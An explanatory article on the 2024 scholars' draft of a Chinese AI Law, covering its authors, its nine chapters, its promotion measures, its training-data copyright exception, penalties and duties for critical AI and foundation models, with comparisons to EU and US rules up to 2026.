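# The 2024 Scholars' Draft of a Chinese Artificial Intelligence Law

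## What is the scholars' draft, and who wrote it?

The *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars)*, or scholars' draft, is a complete text for a national Chinese law on artificial intelligence. Seven Chinese specialists, most of them legal academics, wrote it, led by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law. They released it in Beijing on 16 March 2024 as advice to the eventual drafters of the official law, and it has no official standing. It has 96 articles in nine chapters and reads like a finished statute, except that the last article leaves the date of entry into force blank.

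The scholars released the draft days after the European Parliament voted to adopt the EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law. Cheng Ying, one of the seven drafters, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the draft takes a different approach because China's values, regulatory system and industry differ from Europe's.

By then China already had some narrow rules on AI. Regulators had issued one set for recommendation algorithms (software that picks which news, videos or goods each person sees) and another for "deep synthesis" (software that fabricates or alters images, sound and video). Measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), a law firm's survey of the field. *人工智能法* ("AI Law"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a printed roundtable that included six of the seven drafters, explains why these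 rules were not enough. Zhou Hui, a contributor from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said their low legal rank limits both what they can cover and what regulators can do under them. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, added that the rules covered only services because of the internet regulator's limited remit. He wanted a law that also covers products, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots.

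### How China makes a law

The National People's Congress is China's legislature, and its Standing Committee, a smaller body, passes most laws. Only the full Congress can enact the basic criminal and civil laws and those on state organs. The Standing Committee can pass all others, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. The government has planned to submit an AI law to the Standing Committee.

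A government bill usually appears first in the annual legislative plan of the State Council, China's cabinet. The plan lists the bills the State Council intends to submit to the Standing Committee and names the ministries responsible for drafting them. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the top court, the top prosecutor's office, the Central Military Commission, a few other state bodies and any ten members of the Standing Committee can also submit bills, but universities and groups of professors cannot.

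The Standing Committee's leadership, the Council of Chairpersons, decides whether a bill goes on the agenda and may advise the sponsor to revise it first. Members then normally deliberate on the bill at three meetings, and hear the sponsor explain it at the first. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee revises the text during the deliberations and reports to the second and third meetings. The draft also goes out for at least 30 days of public comment, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. The bill passes if a majority of all Standing Committee members vote for it. The President then promulgates the law and cannot veto it.

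NPC Observer estimates that three reviews typically take six to fourteen months. A bill can pass after two reviews if the parties largely agree on it. The Council of Chairpersons may end deliberation on a bill if a dispute over whether the law is needed or workable has held it up for two years.

The AI law had barely entered this process when the scholars published their draft. The State Council (2023) released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June. The annex, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), first lists 17 bills for submission, each with the ministry or agency in charge of drafting it. It then lists 34 bills that the government was only "preparing" to submit, with no ministry or agency named. The AI law is in the second group, between a radio and television law and a law on pharmacists. Press coverage such as Feng's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (2023)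 blurred the difference by putting the AI law among more than 50 measures up for review, roughly the total of the two groups.

The 2024 plan appeared on 9 May, nearly two months after the scholars' draft. China IP Law Update's *China’s State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024) counted 21 bills for submission. The AI law was again only a preparatory project, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a law firm's notice, said the State Council would submit the bill for review in 2024, a firmer commitment than a place on the preparatory list. It also reported that no official draft was public.

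Academics get involved at this early stage because the text is still open to change. The Legislation Law lets the authorities invite experts to help draft a technical bill, or entrust the drafting to a research institution. Scholars also publish drafts independently, and according to the Global Times, two or three such drafts usually appear before an important law. A full draft has an advantage over a policy paper because scholars must decide on definitions, who enforces the rules and who pays for harm, and officials can borrow a single article without taking the rest. Zhang told the Global Times that she believed the draft would give direction to future legislation.

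*Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) traces two competing academic drafts to the State Council's June 2023 plan. One is her group's, and the other is the model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (the CASS model law), whose version 1.0 dates from August 2023. The English labels for the two overlap, because an editor's note in DigiChina's translation of the CASS text, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), calls that text an "unofficial scholars' draft" as well.

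### The drafting group

The published text names seven authors:

- Zhang Linghan, professor, China University of Political Science and Law
- Yang Jianjun, professor, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, senior engineer, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- Zhao Jingwu, associate professor, Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, associate professor, East China University of Political Science and Law
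- Zheng Zhifeng, professor, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, associate professor, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

Zhang was also one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.

Accounts differ slightly on which institutions the drafters represent. Akin's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) credits seven law schools, with support from other universities. Zheng, himself one of the group, also wrote of seven "schools" in the roundtable. The author list has six universities and CAICT, a research academy affiliated with the government, which matches the Global Times's description of "seven universities and research institutions". The difference matters a little because one of the seven drafters came from a body close to the ministries that would help run an AI law, though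 her involvement does not make the text a government draft.

The draft's Chinese title marks it as scholars' suggestions, and a research institute at East China University of Political Science and Law posted it openly on the messaging platform WeChat. A second misunderstanding comes from the English translation, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published in May 2024. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* introduces the text as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which a reader could easily take to mean an early version of the government's bill, leaked or circulated for comment. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, which is accurate as long as "proposed"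 is not read as "introduced in the legislature".

### The nine chapters and the basic terms

The draft's chapters set out measures to promote AI before any duties on the companies that make it, and this order shows something of the authors' priorities.

| Chapter | Articles | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–13 | Purpose, scope and principles |
| II. Development and promotion | 14–31 | Computing power, data, research, funding |
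| III. Users' rights and interests | 32–40 | Equality, information, explanation, work |
| IV. Obligations of developers and providers | 41–57 | General safety duties, then extra duties for "critical AI" |
| V. Supervision and management | 58–68 | Government departments and their powers |
| VI. Special application scenarios | 69–77 | Rules for particular uses of AI |
| VII. International cooperation | 78–81 | Global governance, countermeasures, aid |
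| VIII. Legal liability | 82–93 | Fines, compensation, exemptions |
| IX. Supplementary provisions | 94–96 | Definitions, exclusions, entry into force |

The draft defines its terms at the end, in Article 94. It defines artificial intelligence as technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour, for special or general purposes, in order to predict, recommend, decide or generate content. In the roundtable, Han defended the length of this definition. He argued that "simulating intelligent behaviour" alone would cover many ordinary automated systems, so the group added the purpose and the use.

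The draft places duties on three kinds of party. A *developer* develops AI products and services, a *provider* offers them, and a *user* uses them. Each can be a person or an organisation, and the definitions allow one company to be all three. "User" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. A newspaper that writes articles with a language model is a user, and so is a company that screens job applicants with software it bought.

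The law would cover these activities within mainland China, and also abroad where they may affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations there. Article 95 exempts personal and household use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI, and leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. Han reasoned that without the research exemption, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments meant for companies with a product to sell. The household exemption probably only relieves ordinary people of a user's duties and leaves their rights under Chapter III intact, because that chapter works mainly through obligations on developers and providers, whose activity the law would still cover.

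### Users' rights

In the roundtable, Zhang described Chapter III as applying the principle that innovation should not come at the expense of individual rights. The chapter starts with equal treatment, requiring developers and providers to take reasonable measures against discrimination by gender, faith, region, age, ethnicity or economic capacity. Providers must tell users what a product does, roughly how it works, its limits and risks, and how to complain. Developers and providers may not use AI to assess a person's habits, interests, health, finances or credit without that person's consent or another legal ground.

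Article 35 contains the strongest rights. Users may withdraw from AI or refuse it, except where AI is part of a product's basic functions. Anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect can ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and ask the provider to make it again with human involvement.

This helps people who never chose to use AI. If a bank turns down a loan application based on a scoring system's output, the applicant can invoke the article as someone affected by the system, despite not being its user. The example also shows two weaknesses. First, requests for an explanation and a fresh decision go to the *provider*. If the bank bought the system from a software firm, the provider may be that firm, which did not make the decision and knows little about the applicant. Second, the right to reject applies only to decisions made "solely" by AI.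 The article sets no standard for how much human involvement counts, so having a bank employee approve every score without reading it might be enough to defeat the right.

The draft places the duty to workers directly on the employer, which avoids the first of these problems. Under Article 37, an employer must explain the scope, basic functions and legal basis of its AI when it signs a labour contract. It may not punish or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of AI, use AI to lengthen working hours illegally, or use it in internal management in ways that invade privacy. The word "solely" again makes it unclear whether the rule applies when a manager merely signs off on the AI's decision.

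Article 36 covers who owns AI output. Text, images and inventions made with AI can receive copyright or patent protection depending on how much the user contributed, but the holder must be a person or a legal entity. If the user and provider have no agreement on ownership, the rights go to the user. This approach is close to that of Chinese courts, which, according to McLellan and colleagues, have tended to look for "sufficient" human input before granting copyright.

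The remaining articles require developers and providers to consider the needs of the elderly, people with disabilities and minors, and bar them from offering minors features that induce addiction. Under Article 40, people can sue if a provider rejects or neglects their request, so enforcing these rights does not depend on a regulator's willingness to act.

### Special applications

Chapter VI covers nine uses of AI, with one article on each. For government decisions, court work and medicine, the central rule is that AI output may serve only as a reference. People may also stop dealing with an AI system in judicial work at any time, and anyone who uses AI in medical services needs the appropriate licences.

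The other articles fit their rules to the use:

- **News.** An outlet that uses AI must set up a special procedure to review and approve what it publishes, ensure accuracy and label AI content visibly.
- **Social bots.** Providers must control how much automated accounts post and check the content, and users may not manipulate opinion about products or businesses with them.
- **Biometrics.** Processing faces, fingerprints and the like requires a specific purpose and sufficient necessity. If a non-biometric method would do the job, it has preference.
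- **Driving.** Autonomous vehicles need permits from road testing through to commercial operation. In an emergency they may not treat other road users unreasonably differently, a rule aimed at the old question of whom a car should spare.
- **Social credit.** AI may score people and businesses for creditworthiness, but the scoring may not infringe anyone's equal access to public services.

Article 77, the last in the chapter, places safety duties on developers of general-purpose AI.

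Zheng defended the chapter by arguing that different uses of AI raise different legal problems and that China had not finished writing laws for them. In Zheng's view, a general statute could settle the typical problem in each field and guide the detailed laws to come. Cheng was less sure that a general law should go that far. She preferred broad provisions to detailed ones and recommended separate industry legislation for road-test permits and liability in medical AI.

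In his contribution to the roundtable, Yang asked for tougher limits than those in the draft he had signed. He wanted the law to forbid certain evaluations of people based on their faces or fingerprints, as well as AI systems that give individuals a social rating or read their emotions at work and in education. Chapter VI of the draft attaches conditions to biometrics and social credit scoring but bans neither, and it has no rule on emotion recognition.

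## How does the draft promote AI development, and why?

### The drafters' reasons

Zhang Linghan bases her case for a law that promotes AI on China's place in the industry. In the 2024 roundtable, she called the United States the front-runner and China a "leading chaser". She also cited Premier Li Qiang's remark to German business representatives in June 2023 that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. "Insecurity" here is the opposite of *anquan*, the Chinese term for both safety and security. By this reasoning, slow growth is a safety problem, and a rule that holds AI back harms safety as well as the economy.

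Zhang concluded that the law should have a chapter on promotion, built around algorithms, computing power and data. It should also limit the heavier duties to a small class of AI, tolerate some mistakes by innovators and reduce liability for firms that comply.

In the journal Law Science, Zhang Linghan's *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?", 2024) proposed a statute in the style of "general provisions", which lays down principles and basic institutions and leaves the detail for later. Because nobody can predict how AI will develop, she argued, regulators should complete the system in stages. Two years later, China was regulating in stages, but without the general law. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) wrote that China's approach stood out for rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems rather than for "a single overarching law".

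Cheng Ying's reasons are more practical. She reported in the roundtable that Chinese developers trained their large models mostly on foreign open datasets, because good Chinese ones were slow to appear. Developers could collect text from local government portals and the main news sites, but copyright made it hard to use commercial data or CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic papers. She cited surveys but gave no figures. She also argued that other countries were more permissive, and that American case law tended to treat training as fair use. The second claim was premature in May 2024, when the New York Times's suit over the use of its articles for training was still undecided.

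Cheng also worried that uniform rules favour big firms. Small companies have less data and computing power, find it harder to recruit, and often know little about the rules, so a duty that a large company hands to its legal department can keep a small competitor out of the market. Cheng wanted simpler filing for small firms, easier entry to supervised trials and help with testing costs. The draft includes only part of this. It would give small firms access to public computing power and data, but no lighter filing procedure or reduced set of duties.

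Zhao Jingwu, writing with Zhou Ruijue, a computer scientist outside the drafting group, put innovation first among the law's aims and complained that legal scholars often overlook it. He argued that they had made risk prevention their standard framework, although it helps innovation only indirectly. He wanted to rely mainly on the market, with the state supplying what the market will not, such as basic research and resources that early entrants might otherwise keep from later ones. Zhao also thought that the risks of generative AI had become fairly stable and fell into known types. Zhang, by contrast, cited the industry's uncertainty and the chance of unforeseen risks to justify the draft's adjustable risk grades and emergency procedures.

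Yang Jianjun gave safety as much weight as development, and in places more. He called it the precondition and foundation of AI's long-term development, and wanted the law to promote the industry once it had technical and social risks under control. Zhang, by contrast, saw security as a product of development. The draft's opening article is closer to Zhao's view, since it lists innovation and industry before national security and individual rights. The phrase "equal weight" for development and security appears only in Article 78, on China's position in international governance.

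Support for promotion extended beyond the drafters. Shi Jianzhong, a vice president of Zhang's university, told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that China needed a law to promote AI and not merely regulate it, because the international environment had put obstacles in its way. MLex's *Chinese legal scholar calls for AI Law to boost development* (2024) reported that he also wanted separate regimes for pre-training data (used in a model's first, broad round of training) and for AI applications.

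### Computing power and public data

Chapter II follows Zhang's plan. Article 16 would have the State plan and connect a network of computing centres and encourage industries to share and trade capacity. The State would also build public platforms to give small and medium-sized firms access to computing power. Article 15 requires builders of this infrastructure to use "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software. Cheng had listed a fragile supply chain and American pressure among China's long-term problems. The requirement probably favours domestic suppliers, even where their chips are slower or cost more.

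Although it is in the chapter on promotion, Article 16 ends by allowing a provincial or higher authority to appoint another operator to manage or take over a computing centre if the centre develops "significant risks" or its operator can no longer run it. This protects customers, such as a hospital or start-up whose models run in a failing data centre, from suddenly losing service. But it is a serious risk for the centre's owner and for anyone deciding whether to invest in a new one, because the article does not define "significant risks", limit the length of a takeover or provide for compensation.

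Under Articles 20 and 21, the State would encourage companies and other organisations to build good datasets and develop labelling standards, and provincial governments would have to open more public data, pool it for AI, and ensure that small firms and individual developers can use it fairly. But according to Cheng, government websites were already one of the main sources for Chinese models. More public data would help with some tasks, such as traffic or weather forecasting, but would not supply the books, journals and commercial archives that she said developers lacked. The draft relies on Article 24 for those.

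### Training on copyrighted work

Article 24 lets a developer train a model on other people's copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use meets three conditions:

1. It differs from the data's original purpose or function.
2. It does not affect the normal use of the data.
3. It does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate rights and interests.

Cheng's notes in the roundtable describe the first condition as "transformative use", an idea familiar from American copyright law. Using most ordinary material would meet this condition. People write novels to be read, for example, while a developer uses them to extract patterns of language. Using a dataset made for training AI would not meet it, because training is the dataset's original purpose. People's Daily Online's *为创新护航 为安全划界* (2026) describes a company that spent almost three years collecting speech recordings, then found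 some of them available for download on another firm's website. A developer who trained a speech model on those recordings could hardly claim a new purpose.

The other two conditions come almost word for word from China's Copyright Law, and most disputes would be about them. Suppose a developer trains an image generator on a photo agency's catalogue. The developer would argue that normal use continues because the agency can still license its pictures. The agency would reply that its customers now generate pictures instead of buying them. Article 24 does not settle whether competition from a model's output counts as harm from its training. Whether the draft would allow training on copyrighted material "in most cases", as CSET's introduction to its translation says, depends on how courts would answer this question.

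Article 24 removes the need for a copyright licence, but it would not require a database such as CNKI to open its archive to developers. Article 95 also excludes free open-source AI and scientific research from the law's scope, so on a literal reading, developers in those fields could not rely on Article 24.

A developer that uses the exception must still mark the source of the data "in a conspicuous manner". Cheng's notes connect this rule to an author's right to be named, which is easy to respect when a textbook quotes a poem. But a language model may be trained on billions of pages by very many authors, and there is normally no record of which pages shaped a given sentence. Developers therefore cannot realistically mark every answer with its sources, and a list of every author would be too long to be conspicuous. A developer could publish a list of the datasets, websites and archives it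 used. Owners could then find out whether their work was in the training data, although most individual authors would go unnamed.

The draft does not specify which of these it requires. It also leaves the penalty unclear. Marking is not one of the three conditions, so a developer that failed to mark might keep the exception and face only a fine, or might lose the exception and owe damages to every owner. Because the duty is so hard to meet in full, which penalty applies could determine whether Article 24 is useful to companies at all.

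### Chinese law on training data in 2026

China has not adopted a copyright exception of this kind. The 2023 measures on generative AI required providers to use data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property, but did not settle whether training itself is an infringement. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) issued its first set of rules on AI disputes, *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (the Opinions). The 24 items guide judges in applying existing law, and the court noted that China still had no dedicated AI law.

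The Opinions contain no rule on training with copyrighted works. Judge Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said that opinion had been sharply divided, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). An Ranran (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, described both sides using the court's explanatory notes. Supporters of an exception compared training to human learning. They argued that training does not interfere with the normal use of a work or usually reproduce it, and that licensing huge numbers of works from scattered owners would cost too much. Opponents replied that models sometimes do reproduce works or produce competing ones, that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that the existing fair use rules cannot cover training.

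Article 24 would remove only the last of these objections, by giving courts a statutory basis for an exception. The dispute over competing output would continue under the article's second and third conditions. For now, the court plans to guide judges through reference cases and answers to their questions, and to make a rule when it has more experience, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026).

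Even without a rule, the Opinions make it risky to train on undocumented data. A copyright owner who sues must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from and how it trained the model. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told An Ranran that this was the most groundbreaking part of the rules. A company that keeps such records could also publish a source list that would make Article 24's marking duty workable.

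The law is clearer for personal information. Developers may generally train on information that a person has lawfully made public, within a reasonable scope, unless that person has expressly refused. They need consent if the use has a major effect on the person's rights. Courts judge what is reasonable by whether training requires the information, how sensitive it is, and what use the person could have expected when making it public.

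Using faces and voices as training data remains difficult. The intellectual property lawyer You Yunting (2026), in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, noted that the Supreme People's Court's rule mostly restates the Personal Information Protection Law, which also requires separate consent for sensitive data such as biometrics. An ordinary holiday photo might be exempt if nobody uses it to identify the person. He thought the court favoured this reading but could not say so openly because of the statute, and he expected companies to keep their training data secret. The court was firmer on cloned voices. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reported that using someone's voice as training data to generate a recognisable imitation without their consent infringes that person's rights.

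Article 24 deals only with copyright, so it would not change any of this. A portrait photograph can involve both the photographer's copyright and the sitter's personal information, and a developer would need a legal basis for each.

Under the Opinions, courts will also protect a developer's rights in data it obtained lawfully, for instance by collecting, buying or licensing it. A dataset can have its own copyright if it meets the usual requirements. China Daily's *China's IP strategy adapts to AI era* (2026) reported that the State Council's 2026–30 intellectual property plan would go further by setting ownership rules for datasets and algorithms from the start of the research process. Stronger rights reward companies for building the Chinese datasets that Cheng found lacking, but they make those datasets more expensive for everyone else.

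### Ownership of AI output

Article 36 is meant to give businesses certainty about who owns what they make with AI. By default, the user would own the rights unless the parties agree otherwise, so a design studio could sell AI-assisted drawings without worrying that the software company might claim them. But the provider normally writes the terms of service, and could use them to take the rights for itself.

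Users who want copyright or a patent must also disclose whether AI mainly generated the content. Protection depends on the user's own contribution, so an honest answer may weaken the claim. This gives users a reason to understate AI's role.

In 2026 the Supreme People's Court also left open whether AI output can be copyrighted. The court explained in its notes that a work must be a human creation, be original and have some form of expression, and that lawyers still disagree on whether AI output can qualify. But it did decide, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), that a person who uses AI is the inventor if they made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. This fits Article 36, which also calls for a human contribution to AI output.

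### Insurance and supervised pilots

Zhao told the Global Times that the draft would use policy incentives to bring insurers into AI. Article 26 encourages developers and providers to buy insurance, for example against cyberattacks or claims by third parties, and encourages insurers to design suitable products. An insured company would pay a yearly premium rather than bear the small risk of a ruinous claim. Insurance remains voluntary, and Article 26 does not specify an incentive such as a subsidy.

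Article 44 gives insurers a supervisory role. An insured company must keep its AI safe, and its insurer may inspect the system if the contract allows, recommend improvements in writing, and raise the premium or end the contract if the company neglects its duty. CSET translates this duty as maintaining "the safety of insurance policyholders", but in the roundtable Yang referred to the safety of the thing insured, which makes more sense. How well this supervision works would depend on whether insurers can judge the risks of AI. They usually set premiums from records of past losses, and few such records exist for new products.

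Under Article 66, the State would set up regulatory sandboxes, which are pilots in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. A regulator that admits a company must offer it easier conditions, incentives or relief from liability, in areas such as entry requirements, risk assessment and audits. The draft leaves the conditions for admission and the length of a pilot to later rules. It is also unclear whether "liability relief" extends beyond official penalties. If a delivery robot in a pilot injures a pedestrian, a regulator could reasonably waive its own fine. If it could also waive the pedestrian's claim, the pedestrian would have to bear the losses from the injury.

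### Fines, and relief from them

The draft's penalties are high for a law meant to encourage an industry. Under Article 82, regulators first respond to an ordinary violation with a warning, an order to correct the problem and confiscation of any illegal income. They can fine a company that refuses to correct it up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases, the maximum rises to RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, so a company with RMB 20 billion in turnover could be fined up to RMB 1 billion. In these cases, regulators may also suspend the business, fine the responsible managers up to RMB 1 million each and temporarily bar them from senior posts. The Personal Information Protection Law sets the same maximum fines.

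Article 93 lets regulators reduce or waive a penalty if a developer, provider or user has a working system for managing AI risks, cooperates with investigators, corrects the problem and accepts the penalty. Developers and providers that admit guilt may also get lighter criminal punishment, or none. In the roundtable, Zhang said the relief from criminal liability also covers users, but the article's text mentions only developers and providers.

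For small breaches the relief adds little, because a company that corrects the problem when told to would not face the RMB 1 million fine anyway. It matters mainly in serious cases, where it could save a company tens of millions of yuan. That gives firms a good reason to invest in safety before anything goes wrong. But Article 93 has no test for whether a compliance system is "effectively" in use, so a lenient official might accept a long manual as proof. Large companies are also more likely to have compliance staff. Without a simpler standard for small firms, the article could give large ones the advantage Cheng warned about.

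### How much of the promotion is binding?

Most of Chapter II consists of statements that the State "supports", "encourages" or "promotes" something, such as key technologies, open-source projects, security technology, cooperation between companies and universities, or the training of AI specialists. Other articles require provincial authorities to put AI into their development plans and public buyers to give priority to safe and reliable AI products. Even these give a company little to enforce. A start-up that cannot get time on a public computing platform could cite Article 16, but the article sets no amount, price or deadline that a court could apply.

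The provisions that change someone's legal position are fewer:

| Provision | What changes | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 16, last paragraph | Authorities may replace the operator of a computing centre | Officials decide |
| Art. 24 | Developers may train on copyrighted data without permission or payment | Automatic if the three conditions hold |
| Art. 36 | Users own the rights in AI output | Automatic, unless a contract provides otherwise |
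| Art. 44 | Insurers may raise premiums or cancel cover | Insurer decides, if the insured neglects safety |
| Art. 66 | Companies in pilots get some form of relief | Officials must act, but choose the form |
| Art. 93 | Firms with working compliance systems get lower penalties | Officials and courts may refuse |

Of the 18 articles in Chapter II, only Article 24 gives developers a new right they could use as a defence in court. The softer clauses can still matter because Chinese ministries and provinces use national laws to justify budgets and plans. But the State Council adopted a national AI development plan in 2017 without an AI law, and it could fund computing centres or open public data in the same way. A copyright exception or relief from criminal punishment does need legislation. Articles 24, 66 and 93 are therefore the main reasons to call the draft "pro-development", though two of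 them leave much of the benefit to officials' discretion.

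## What safety duties does the draft impose, and how does it treat foundation models?

Most of the draft's safety duties are in Chapter IV. Articles 41 to 49 apply to every developer and provider within the law's scope. Articles 50 to 57 add duties for critical AI, a class that officials would identify product by product.

### Duties on every developer and provider

Article 42 requires developers and providers to assess a product's risks before they offer it. They must consider possible bias, effects on individuals and the public, whether any legally required ethics review has taken place, and whether the safeguards fit the risk. They can do the assessment themselves or hire an outside firm. They must repeat it after a significant change and keep the report for at least three years, but they need not send it to anyone. For a company that updates its model every few weeks, the cost of these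 assessments depends largely on what counts as "significant", which the article does not define.

Article 41 requires developers and providers, after launch, to check regularly for vulnerabilities, watch for attacks in real time and keep logs. Under Article 43 they must deal with any security incident at once and report major ones promptly. The article leaves the reporting rules to the State Council's departments, so it does not define "major" or set a deadline in hours.

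Developers must also improve the accuracy and diversity of their training data. Providers must explain whom a product is for and how to use it safely. If a provider finds someone using its product to break the law, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user and report the case.

Article 47 requires providers to take measures against "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, and to stop, remove and report illegal content when they find it. Unlike Article 43, it has no threshold of seriousness. A chatbot that answers millions of questions a day will sometimes produce something illegal. Read literally, the article requires its provider to report every case it discovers, which gives providers a reason to search less thoroughly.

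Article 48 requires AI-generated content to carry a hidden, traceable marker, plus a visible label where the public might otherwise be misled, and prohibits anyone from removing either.

Article 41 softens these duties by tying countermeasures to the size and likelihood of the risk, the state of the technology and the cost. A two-person firm offering a photo filter would not need a security team like a bank's, but it would still need a risk assessment. It would not need a licence unless another law required one. The CASS model law, by contrast, would itself require licences for some AI activities.

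### Extra duties for critical AI

Article 50 defines critical AI as:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as the systems behind a power grid
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom, dignity or similar personal rights
- foundation models (large models on which companies build other AI products) that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use
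- other cases that laws and administrative regulations may add

The table compares the two levels of duty.

| Matter | All AI in scope | Critical AI, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before launch and after significant changes | At least once a year, with a report to the authorities |
| Incidents | Respond to all, report major ones | Have an emergency plan, report all |
| Organisation | No special structure | A security office and a named person in charge |
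| Registration | Only if other rules require it | Within 7 working days of official notice |
| Users | General information on limits and risks | Notice of risks found later, and a practical way to supervise the system |
| Company changes | No special duty | Report a merger, division or dissolution |

Under Article 62, officials identify critical AI and announce the results. The provider then registers on a national platform, and the responsible department has 30 working days to accept the filing or ask for more material. The article also provides for random inspections, outside audits and emergency drills, so regulators could check a company's account of its product.

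*Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shift away from barriers to entry. A company can develop and launch a product without prior approval, and takes on the heavier duties only after designation. A start-up therefore doesn't have to pay for a security office before it knows whether there is demand for its product. Officials could look for candidates for designation in the internet regulator's register, where providers of many algorithms must already register them. It had 2,579 entries by August 2024.

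But late designation fits badly with Article 51, which requires developers to plan, build and run their security measures together with the AI. A developer notified a year after launch can no longer do that, so a careful company would have to guess in advance whether its product will count as critical. Article 61 makes guessing harder because it requires the authorities to keep adjusting their grading standards as the technology changes.

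### Does the draft regulate only critical AI?

Cheng Ying told the Global Times that the draft "only focuses on regulating key AI", meaning critical AI. She contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI into four levels of risk, bans some uses and treats eight areas of application as high-risk.

Her claim is wrong if taken literally, because Articles 41 to 49 bind every developer or provider in scope, as do most of the users' rights in Chapter III. The claim is fairer if "regulating" means the special supervision in Article 62, which applies only to critical AI.

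Even then, the contrast with Europe is weaker than Cheng suggested. In her own contribution to the roundtable two months later, she wrote that most of the EU Act's duties apply only to high-risk AI, and recommended a similar focus for China. The draft is broader than the EU Act on this point. Article 42 would require a company selling software that sorts holiday photos to complete a risk assessment, while most of the EU Act would not apply to that company.

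The draft's list of critical AI is short but could cover many products. Software used in hiring, policing, hospitals and care homes could qualify as having "a significant impact" on life, freedom or dignity. The number of products covered would depend on the officials who apply the list.

Cheng was right that the draft prohibits no type of AI outright, although it forbids particular conduct, such as removing labels. Besides the bans described earlier, Yang Jianjun wanted the law to prevent the use of deepfakes. He also said Chinese lawmakers should closely watch Europe's strict controls on facial recognition in public places.

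The EU has since delayed some of its AI rules and added new bans. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the first substantive amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry body. Much of the strict regulation Cheng described therefore does not apply yet. The amendment also bans AI that makes intimate images of people without their explicit consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The first ban is close to part of what Yang wanted. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

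Her comparison with the United States is out of date. She cited President Biden's 2023 executive order as a light approach because it required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

The scholars' draft is strict compared with current American federal law. The American dispute in 2026 is largely about state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a bill by a Republican and a Democrat that would override those laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had opposed every federal attempt to override them since December 2025. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress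 Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an appetite in Congress for heavier regulation, but noted that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

### Foundation models and general-purpose AI

The draft both supports and supervises foundation models. Article 17 commits the State to helping organisations develop them and to building up the basic theory of general-purpose AI. The article also has the oversight departments direct industry bodies to draw up a catalogue of recommended models, along with guidelines on sharing the benefits when models are transferred.

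Supervision begins with Article 50, which gives no figures for computing power, parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) or scale of use. The EU Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the revoked American order set its threshold at 10²⁶. Caputo argues that such thresholds may miss the source of new abilities, because "reasoning" models improve through more computation when they answer a question as well as through larger-scale training.

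Leaving the figures to officials makes them easier to revise. Including "scale of use" also covers models that a training threshold would miss, since a model trained with little compute can do widespread harm if it has 200 million users. But the article does not make clear whether a model must reach all three levels or just one. If it must reach all three, a very capable model with few users would not be critical on this ground.

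In the roundtable, Zhang paraphrased this category as foundation models that reach "a certain level of capability", which is a different test. Computing power and size only roughly indicate what a model can do, and they become less reliable as training methods improve. If her version reflects the drafters' aim, the article would work better with a direct test of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network.

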